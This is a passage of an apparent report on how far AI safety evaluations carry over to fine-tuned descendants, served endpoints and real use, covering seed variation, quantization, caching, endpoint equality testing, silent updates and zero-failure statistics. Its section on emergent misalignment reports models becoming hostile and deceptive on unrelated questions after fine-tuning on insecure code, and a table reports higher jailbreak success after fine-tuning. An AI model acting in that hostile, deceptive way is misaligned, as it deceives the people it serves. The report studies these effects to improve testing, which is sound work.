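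| Source | Models compared | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 2 parents, 2 datasets, 5 seeds | More compliance with unsafe instructions in every case |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 4 parents, 5 datasets, 4 settings | On average, 1 parent's descendants ended less safe, 2 about the same and 1 safer |
| *SafeGene* | 5 families, 4 tasks | Successful attacks rose from 32.2 to 39.9 percent on average |
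| *JMedEthicBench* | 2 medical models and their parents | Safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and from 6.40 to 4.85 |
| *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* | Several medical models and their parents | UltraMedical improved, three others got worse, and the change in MedGemma depended on its size |

A parent model's safety result is thus a poor guarantee of its descendants' safety. Descendants usually become moderately less safe, and a buyer can't tell from the parent alone whether a given descendant will.

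We can't use these studies to estimate what share of public fine-tuned models are less safe than their parents, because none sampled models at random. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for instance, sampled nine models related to one parent and five related to another. It deliberately included models whose makers had removed the refusals on purpose. The paper warns that this selection is biased, so its average would describe only the models in that collection.

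In 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became hostile and deceptive on unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 openly available models, each with two random seeds. To separate the effect from ordinary damage caused by fine-tuning, they compared every model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two of the 12 became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with just one.

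For those three, a single experiment could have led to either conclusion. The seeds may still have had similar effects, since a result can fall just short of statistical significance in one run and just past it in the next. But in DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected model, the size of the effect did vary: the insecure code lowered its alignment score by 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid the problem by stopping the fine-tuning early, once the model had learned most of the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes the phenomenon as brittle and very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

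Researchers have also measured seed variation in fine-tuning for ordinary skills. According to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points over five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error normally quoted. It compares running each recipe once to measuring two objects without knowing the ruler's precision.

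### Models that developers train once

Repeating a fine-tuning run may take hours on one processor, but repeating the original training of a large model takes far more processor time. The largest set of repeated runs mentioned in these papers is ten models with 7 billion weights, which took about 15,000 processor-hours each, according to Chang and colleagues. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, use far more computing per run and rarely train the same recipe twice, so the variation between runs of these models is mostly unmeasured.

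Even research papers on much smaller models often rely on single runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses single runs for its main experiments because of the cost, but repeats the most important one with three random seeds at 3 billion weights. The effect on most kinds of task had the same direction in all three runs. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a small harm or a small benefit.

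*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses a check that requires less compute. It repeats the last 10 percent of one model's training three times with different data. The average scores were very close, at 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent, but the three models share nine-tenths of their training, so they resemble units from one lot more than units from three. A stable average also doesn't guarantee stable refusals. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and others in which versions of one run that differed only in the last 1 percent of the training text refused differently after identical safety training.

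Frontier models may vary less than small ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next piece of text. Late in training, larger models grew more alike again, while smaller ones never did. But in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the extra similarity from sharing a run showed no clear trend with size, at 0.20 for 150 million weights, 0.21 for 300 million and 0.17 for 1 billion. Some behaviour may also not appear in small models at all. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so repeating the experiment a hundred times with small models would not have shown how much it varies.

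The missing runs don't matter much for the released model, because the developer evaluates the same checkpoint it then copies, much as NASA tests parts from the lot that will fly. Few hardware manufacturers can do as well. The missing runs matter when somebody treats the result as evidence about the recipe, for example to argue that a kind of safety training works or that the next model will be safe because this one was. By the zero-failure rule, one good run shows at 95 percent confidence only that at least 5 percent of runs from that recipe would be good. Training a successor could supply a second run, but developers almost always change the recipe first.

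## Measured differences between served copies of the same AI model

Even if a developer evaluates the exact checkpoint it releases, users reach that checkpoint through endpoints whose providers each choose their own precision, software and settings. If anyone may download the model, many companies make those choices separately, so their customers may not get the same product even if every company starts from the same files. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 providers on the Chinese service AI Ping in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

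### The path of a request

Large AI providers run the same model on several groups of servers, which have different chips or different limits on text length. A router picks a server for each request and can send it to the wrong group.

Software on the server then joins the standing instructions, the conversation and the descriptions of available tools into one text, using a prompt template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model learned one layout in training. If the template departs from that layout, the model may ignore a tool, or write its request to use one in a form that the shop's software can't read. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had this kind of problem on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of Kimi K2 that come with a later version of the template.

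Many providers add filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them, so two endpoints with the same weights can block different requests or answers. A company that tests a model through the developer's endpoint tests the weights and filters together, but gets only the weights if it later downloads the model.

The server generates the model's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. The top-p setting excludes the least likely tokens. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for Kimi models to incorrect values for such settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in the thinking mode of its own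 service.

Served copies of a model can give different answers even when their weights are the same, but quantization changes the weights themselves. A provider might convert them from 16 bits per number to 8 or 4, which rounds each weight to the nearest value the smaller format can hold. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so engineers usually divide the weights into groups and give each group its own scale. Conversion methods differ in how they form the groups and which weights they keep at higher precision, so two four-bit builds of the same model can contain different numbers.

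### One question, a thousand times

Even a single endpoint with fixed weights and settings may give different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,230 again, and so does adding a second 4. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service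 at that moment.

The differences are usually far too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the new token. In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this variation doesn't indicate poor quality.

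The lab then rewrote the server's arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode, built on the lab's work, for SGLang, another serving program.

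Caching can change answers too. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse its stored calculations for that part. This saves a lot of computation for agents, programs in which a model takes many steps and sends back the whole history each time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect by sending requests at temperature 0 and one at a time, which rules out batching as a cause. The test used 80 tasks in which a model used tools over several turns. With the cache off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten configurations. With the cache on, the model took a different path from the uncached run in many tasks. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, this happened in 37.4 percent of tasks at 16-bit precision and 82.5 percent at four-bit.

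These percentages are high partly because each task took about ten requests, and a single changed token was enough to count a task as different. If the chance of a change was the same at every request, it was about 5 percent per request at 16 bits and 16 percent at four bits. Running the four-bit weights through the 16-bit routines produced about as much divergence as at 16 bits, so most of the increase seems to come from the routines for quantized arithmetic rather than the rounded weights.

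On a set of school mathematics problems, the cache changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in the total number correct. A company that only wants good average performance can mostly ignore this. It matters more to an engineer trying to reproduce a failure, because the request does not include the state of the cache at the time and the log may not record it.

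### Quantized builds from two sources

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized build, often from someone other than the developer. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 series of such builds, 13 from the distributor Ollama and 14 from Unsloth, each at several levels of compression. They asked the models to use 429 rare English words in sentences and, separately, to define them.

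At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion weights could no longer correctly define 20 to 67 percent of the words they had defined correctly before. Their ability to use the words in sentences declined much less. At 16 bits, IBM's Granite could define "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression, it labelled the word as not recognised English and wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". The model's English stayed fluent, so someone reading a few sample sentences could easily have missed the damage.

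Ollama supplies several popular models at four-bit compression by default. At that level, Singh and colleagues found no clear loss in any model with at least 1 billion weights. Models with more than about 3 billion weights mostly kept their definitions even at 2.6 bits.

Builds of the same model from Ollama and Unsloth gave different results, so the model's name and number of bits don't fully identify the product. Perplexity, a common quick check that measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, doesn't fully distinguish builds either. It rose by 47.6 percent in one build and 44.7 percent in another, but the first lost 43.6 percent of its definitions and the second only 3.6 percent. Singh and colleagues conclude that each build needs its own validation, much as JEDEC asks for requalification after a process change.

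Many individual answers can also change while the average stays the same. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Hua and others of 50 quantized models on 13 tests of social bias, in which up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. These switches matter more than the score to a company that has checked a particular list of prompts and found no bad answers.

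### Nineteen endpoints of gpt-oss-120B

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 78 endpoints, 19 of them serving gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. They sent the same questions to each endpoint and also measured speed and price:

| Measure | Lowest of the 19 | Highest of the 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality composite (0 to 100) | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 41.5% | 51.0% |
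| HumanEval+, a programming test | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Length of text handled reliably (tokens) | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| Output speed (tokens per second) | 248 | 2,988 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.65 |

The AIME accuracies of 51.0 and 41.5 differ by 9.5 points, which matches the figure in the discussion of the results. However, the abstract reports a gap of up to 12.5 points on mathematics and code, and the caption to these results attributes the 12.5 points to AIME. The discrepancy is unexplained, so 9.5 is the safer figure to quote.

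A gap between the best and worst of 19 endpoints on AIME 2025 is weak evidence that the endpoints differ, unless the testers repeated the contest many times. The contest has 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. If all 19 endpoints served exactly the same model, with a 46 percent chance of solving each problem, and each took the contest once, the standard error of a score would be 9 points, and the best and worst scores would typically be more than 30 points apart. With 32 attempts at each problem, the typical gap would still be about 6 points. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers these figures somewhat.

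The relationship between scores and labels is better evidence of real differences between the endpoints. Providers sold six of the endpoints under labels such as Turbo, Fast or FP8 (an eight-bit format). These six averaged 9.0 points lower than the other 13 on AIME and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance.

The better group's AIME scores are oddly close together, though. If no endpoint scored above 51.0 or below 41.5, and the groups averaged 9.0 points apart, then the better group must have averaged at least 50.5, which is within half a point of the best of its 13 endpoints. With 32 attempts per problem, chance would usually put the best of 13 identical endpoints one to three points above their average. The testers would have needed several hundred attempts per problem to get scores this close. The direction of the effect is plausible, but somebody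 should repeat the comparison before a buyer relies on its size.

Gao, Wang and Yu also gave each endpoint a fidelity score by comparing its token probabilities on 1,024 prompts with those of a reference. The six averaged 92.1 and the other 13 averaged 99.7. The reference was an endpoint run by the chip company Cerebras. They describe it as full precision because it uses BF16, a 16-bit format. But OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B with most of its weights in MXFP4, a format of roughly four bits, so a 16-bit copy of those weights takes more memory but contains no more information.

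An eight-bit copy could hold most of the same weights with little or no loss, so something other than weight rounding may have lowered the six endpoints' scores. Their providers may round intermediate results more coarsely or use different settings. The fidelity score measures how closely an endpoint resembles Cerebras's service, which may itself differ from the model that OpenAI evaluated. Gao, Wang and Yu classify a result as second-tier when the developer runs no endpoint to compare with. They also present the comparison as detecting undisclosed quantization, although some of the six endpoints had FP8 in their names. The result shows that the method can separate endpoints with different labels, but does not establish that it can find a provider that hides its quantization.

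Endpoints can also differ in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Li and colleagues, who work for AI Ping and had access to its records, found that prices for a given model tended to stay close to the developer's own, while speed, maximum text length, supported commands and error handling varied more. An endpoint that accepts only half of a long contract is useless for reviewing that contract, however good its answers are. The study did not test whether the answers were equally good.

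### Testing whether an endpoint serves the reference model

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a customer can't identify the model by comparing one answer with another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing two collections of answers. The tester runs the published weights on a trusted computer and collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, then collects the same number from the endpoint being tested. The tester then checks whether both collections could have come from the same source.

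To measure how alike two answers are, they count the positions at which both have the same character. Let *S*(*P*, *P*) be the average similarity between pairs of reference answers to the same prompt, *S*(*Q*, *Q*) the average between pairs from the endpoint, and *S*(*P*, *Q*) the average between one of each. The test calculates

*D* = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*S*(*P*, *Q*).

If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. Suppose instead that reference answers agree with one another at 30 percent of positions, the endpoint's answers agree with one another at 40 percent, and pairs with one answer from each agree at 31 percent. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.31, or 0.08.

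Whether 0.08 is large depends on how much *D* varies by chance. The tester can measure this by drawing two collections from the reference itself, calculating *D* between them, and repeating this 1,000 times. If the endpoint's *D* is higher than 95 percent of those values, the tester concludes that the endpoint serves something other than the reference. An unchanged endpoint will still fail about one time in 20.

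In trials with known alterations, including quantization and hidden watermarks, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions, but this matters little if the two perform equally well. It could also detect light fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

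In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1. They used a stricter 1 percent limit on false alarms and accepted a match with either the 16-bit or the 32-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed. If all 31 had been faithful, fewer than one would have failed on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

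Perplexity, an AI search company, failed every test, and one of its endpoints was about as far from the Llama weights as a different company's model would be. Its answers were less varied than they should have been, so it may have used the correct weights with different sampling settings. Together AI passed every test despite quantizing its models, which it disclosed. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper states, and the company had no part in the work. A failed test shows that an endpoint is different, not necessarily that it's worse. On a programming task, the differences between endpoints in *D* explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gaps between their accuracies.

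*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to three "shadow" services, which claim to offer official models through unofficial channels. It also uses LLMmap, which tries to identify a model from its characteristic answers, and the two methods broadly agreed. On both mathematics and science questions, the test flagged the model that one service sold as GPT-5. The paper warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

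Moonshot instead checks whether vendors' copies of Kimi work as they should. It competes with those vendors, so it has a commercial interest. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes performance as inconsistent across vendors and cites an independent evaluation in which the company's own service did better. However, anyone can run the checks. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the software sends the vendor a fixed set of prompts and compares when and how the model calls tools with what the official service does. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists figures from November 2025 in which the official service called tools 1,958 times and the vendor Fireworks 1,703 times on the same prompts. Random sampling is unlikely to explain a difference that large. All of Fireworks' calls had the correct format, so checking only the format would not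 have revealed the difference.

The newer version of Moonshot's check includes AIME problems because long answers can expose caching faults and quantization damage that short ones hide. It makes 32 attempts at each problem, for a total of 960. The official score is 98.4 percent, and a faithful copy would rarely score below about 97.3 percent by chance, so the check can detect a small drop in average accuracy.

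### Three faults at Anthropic

Each endpoint compared so far behaved in roughly the same way throughout the test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes intermittent faults that affected some users far more than others. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, its serving systems had three separate faults at once.

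The first fault was in routing. From August 5, the router sent 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts, and the answers got worse. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong group. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Google's cloud service, fewer than four requests in a million were misrouted.

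The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips. The setting sometimes caused tokens that made no sense to get a high probability, and some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and a workaround for a different problem had been hiding it. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that these chips sometimes dropped the most likely token, because two steps of the calculation ran at different precisions and gave different answers for which token that was. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround. The shortcut then occasionally returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Like the errors in some of ByteDance's defective GPUs, the fault could change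 when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

None of these faults was in the weights, so even a perfect evaluation of the checkpoint before release would have missed all three. Anthropic also ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of users first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations were too noisy and did not pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

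The routing fault was hard to detect in an average. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally completes 80 percent of tasks, but only 60 percent when requests go to the wrong server. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, overall success falls from 80 to 79.84 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, a tester would need nearly a million tasks before the change and as many after it. During the worst hour, when 16 percent of requests were affected, about 2,600 tasks before and 2,600 after would be enough.

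Rare failures are much easier to find if the tester knows what to look for. For example, Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question. If one answer in 1,000 contained them by mistake, a tester who searched 3,000 answers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, while the errors would barely change the average score. Anthropic has since added such a search to its deployment checks. However, testers don't think to search for stray Thai characters until a user complains about them.

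The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Failures therefore clustered, like defective units in a bad lot. Someone testing in one long conversation would most likely have seen either no faults or many. At the initial rate, and counting each conversation as a single unit, a tester would have needed about 370 separate conversations for a 95 percent chance of reaching the wrong servers at least once.

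### Updates without notice

The August 29 change altered what many users got, but the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic published an account of it a few weeks later. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies changes that noticeably affect users and that the provider doesn't disclose. These can involve new weights, filters, standing instructions, search tools or routing rules.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models on how well they document such changes. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so differences of a point or two mean little. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, and seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system answering a request was the one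 described in the safety report.

Since May 2024, customers have been able to request "deepseek-chat" and get whichever model DeepSeek currently assigns to that name, which has changed several times. This is useful for customers who want the latest version, but they can't rely on the name to get the same model that an earlier test covered. Five of the nine developers documented a way to request one fixed version, though the filters and routing around that version may still change.

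The scorecard measures disclosure, so it can't show how often providers make silent changes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites the best-known example, an old study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent over three months. If half of the test numbers were prime, a model that gave the same answer every time would score 50 percent. The drop could therefore reflect a shift toward answering "not prime" more than a loss of mathematical ability. Either way, the result would have been equally bad for a customer whose software depended on the answers.

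### Endpoint checks as lot acceptance

In a lot acceptance test, the factory knows where each lot begins and ends, and it holds the lot back until the test is done. At a model endpoint, the closest equivalent to a lot is a period in which the provider changes nothing. Only the provider knows when such a period starts and can withhold a new configuration from users until it passes a test. Testing by anyone else is closer to a control chart, since it samples a product that customers are already using.

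Providers are therefore in the best position to do acceptance testing. They could run each new configuration against the old one on the same prompts and release it only if the answers match. Anthropic has developed evaluations meant to distinguish working from broken implementations, and has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. But a provider that quantizes a model to save money has little reason to publish results showing a loss of quality.

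A developer that releases its weights can test other companies' endpoints because it has a reference to compare them with. Moonshot AI gives serving companies early access to test models so that they can find faults before users do, and it plans to publish a continuing table of vendors' results. It reports that the full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is practical for a new model but too slow for a provider that changes its configuration several times a day.

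Customers can run the equality test on their own prompts for less than a dollar each time. If they run it every day at the 5 percent level, they will get about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged endpoint. Each test has a 77 percent chance of detecting a typical lasting change, so two daily tests would detect it about 95 percent of the time. Daily tests could easily miss a fault that lasts a few hours. A test with 250 answers is also likely to miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, there is a 78 percent chance that the sample contains no bad answers.

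Customers of closed models don't have the weights, so they can compare an endpoint's answers only with its earlier answers. This can reveal a change since last month, but not whether last month's version was the one the developer evaluated.

An acceptance test also needs a tolerance. JEDEC's sample sizes correspond to a maximum defect rate, whereas the equality test checks for any difference at all. It will pass almost anything if the tester collects very few answers, and will eventually fail even a harmless change in rounding as the number of answers grows. To use the equality test for acceptance, somebody would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable and pass an endpoint only if the data rule out a larger one. That limit would probably depend on the use, since a change that doesn't matter in a chat about Richard Feynman could matter a lot in a tool that controls payments.

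Independent auditors or regulators could set such limits and publish the results, but they would need permission to test. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking, or that forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage it. A provider that recognised an auditor's account could also send the auditor's requests to a better copy of the model, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during laboratory tests. A provider could in principle attach a cryptographic proof that it had run the agreed weights, but in one experiment cited by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, producing such a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image classifier. For now, an auditor would have to buy access through ordinary accounts and send test prompts at irregular times, mixed with typical requests.

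## From passed AI evaluations to failure rates in use

Exact copies of a model share all their faults, so a tester measuring how often the model fails in use has to sample requests, not copies. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from the requests that users will send, runs each through the endpoint those users will reach, and finds no failures. By the zero-failure rule, the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. If the service answers 100 million similar requests a day, that still allows up to 30,000 daily failures.

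The true number may be far lower, but the developer can't tell from this test. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need to run 300 million prompts without a failure, which is three days of the service's traffic. With the uniform prior that Benedict used, 10,000 passes give about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 requests will all succeed, and this service receives that many in about nine seconds. How much this matters depends on the type of failure. A service can probably tolerate 30,000 badly formatted recipes a day, but not 30,000 sets of working instructions for making a poison gas.

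### When prompts overlap or use changes

Test writers often produce a large set of prompts by varying the details in a smaller set of templates. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 variants each of 100 templates, and all variants of a template pass or fail together, the effective sample size is 100 and the limit rises to 3 in 100, or three million failures a day. Results for real variants are less correlated than that, but even with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for production lots gives an effective sample size of only about 200.

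*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example in which a cautious assessor who doubts that the tests are independent eventually becomes less confident in the software as passes accumulate. A plausible reason is that the assessor would also expect an unbroken run of passes if the tests were near-copies of one another.

The bound also stops holding when the mix of requests changes. Suppose questions about long contracts make up 1 percent of the test and 20 percent of use. The test then contains about 100 of them, and passing them all only limits the failure rate on such questions to 3 percent. At 20 million such questions a day, that allows 600,000 failures, twenty times the figure for the whole service. The test sets no limit on the failure rate for kinds of requests it did not contain. Users also change what they ask once they learn what a new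 model can do, and people trying to misuse it look for requests that work.

### Why failure-free testing of software runs out

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software more than thirty years ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then

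*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After *t*₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of another *t*₀ hours without failure is one half. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer can start with a stronger belief in the system's reliability, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median life is a million hours must essentially believe it before testing.

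Running many copies at once shortens testing, but not enough to make it practical for very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

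Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6. Frequent faults turn up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Across 10,000 machines, each such fault would appear about every six months.

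Butler and Finelli also examined running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million executions, independently, and the system runs once a second, it has about a one in 90 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. To find out which figure is closer, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, but these joint failures must be so rare that measuring them takes as long as the original test. A developer who uses one language model to check another has the same problem, since separately trained models share many weaknesses.

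Some of these problems are less severe for language models. Requests are short, a developer can run many in parallel, and few people demand that a chatbot fail only once in a billion requests. Running three hundred million test prompts would be expensive, but it would not take a century. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) noted a similar change for ordinary software. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt had become whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could detect a wrong result.

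This second doubt is serious for language models because nobody can read millions of answers, so another model usually has to grade them. If the grader catches only 60 percent of failures, 10,000 answers with no recorded failure put an upper limit of 5 in 10,000 on the true failure rate, instead of 3 in 10,000. If the grader never recognises some kind of failure, no number of prompts can set a limit on how often that kind occurs.

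### Adding earlier evidence and monitored use

One reply to these arguments is to count evidence about a system besides its test results. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a modest prior belief, such as "I am 70 percent confident that this program contains no faults", instead of a complete prior distribution. The assessor then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with that belief could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future. This kind of inference gives the probability that a claim about the system is true, given the evidence and the stated belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that this probability means something radically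 different from a classical confidence level, although people base decisions on both.

The 70 percent figure comes from an example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* about a nuclear reactor protection system that may be simple enough to be perfect. If the tests are independent, the worst case is that the other 30 percent of the probability falls on a failure rate just above the limit. In that case, with a limit of 1 in 10,000, passing 10,000 tests raises the assessor's confidence from 70 to 86 percent, and passing 30,000 raises it to 98 percent.

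Nobody can credibly believe that a large language model is perfect in this sense, since many prompts have some small chance of producing a bad answer. But a developer might have a record of earlier models, say three that each turned out to fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. Littlewood and Strigini apply Benedict's formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to development methods, where *n* is the number of past successes, which puts the chance of a fourth success at 80 percent. If the new model also passes 10,000 independent tests, the worst-case confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests is 91 percent. That is higher than the record or the test would give alone, but not dramatically so, which matches Littlewood and Strigini's general conclusion about combining evidence. The calculation also assumes that the new model comes from the same development method as its predecessors, and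 developers usually change the method.

Evidence can partly carry over when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area where 9 percent of scenarios are adverse, down from 14 percent in the old area. The assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in the car. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new area, confidence rises to 84.4 percent, and another 1,000 from the old area raise it to about 89.9 percent. More driving in the old area then adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about the new area.

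Monitored operation can provide far more evidence than any test before release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and others in which operators release a vehicle in stages and each safe stage justifies a larger one. The developer in the first example could do the same. After 10,000 passes, it opens the model to 1% of users, who together send a million requests a day. The limit of 3 failures in 10,000 requests allows up to 300 failures on the first day. If there are none, the limit falls to 3 in a million. The developer can then open the service to everyone, and the limit again allows up to 300 failures a day, compared with 30,000 if it had released the model to everyone immediately.

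This works only if the monitoring detects failures and the first users resemble the rest. It also exposes people to the early failures, so it suits faults a company can fix afterwards.

Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that the limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they had never claimed.

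### Choosing a threshold that gives no failures

Some AI systems produce a score instead of text, and testers can adjust the threshold on that score until the system passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* applies this to software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts. Selling to a child breaks the law, whereas stopping an adult only wastes a shop assistant's time. The tester therefore runs the software on a group of under-age people and sets the threshold just above the highest age it estimates, so that no child in the test gets through. The tester then judges the software by how many adults it lets through without a check.

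In a simulation with 60 under-age faces, the threshold was 23.4 years, and 82 percent of adults passed unchecked. With 600 faces, a single unusually large error by the software raised the threshold to 26.9, and only 71 percent passed. Adding faces to a given set can raise the threshold but cannot lower it.

If the faces are a random sample of the children who will try to buy, the usual bound still holds when the threshold is chosen after seeing the results, although the paper accepts that this choice could make the reliability claim too optimistic. The chance that more than a share *p* of such children score above the highest of the *n* tested is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same expression as for a threshold fixed in advance. But this threshold lacks the margin that a careful manufacturer would have built in. On average, one child in *n* + 1 will get through, or about one in 61 for the smallest test.

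The random sample may not match the children who try to buy alcohol. The simulation used equal numbers of children of each age from 12 to 17, with a typical error of three years. At a threshold of 23.4 years, about 0.45 percent of these children would pass, but about 1.6 percent of the 17-year-olds would. If most of the children who try to buy alcohol are 17, the failure rate in the shop could be nearly four times the rate in the test population, with no change to the software.

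### Forecasting from near misses

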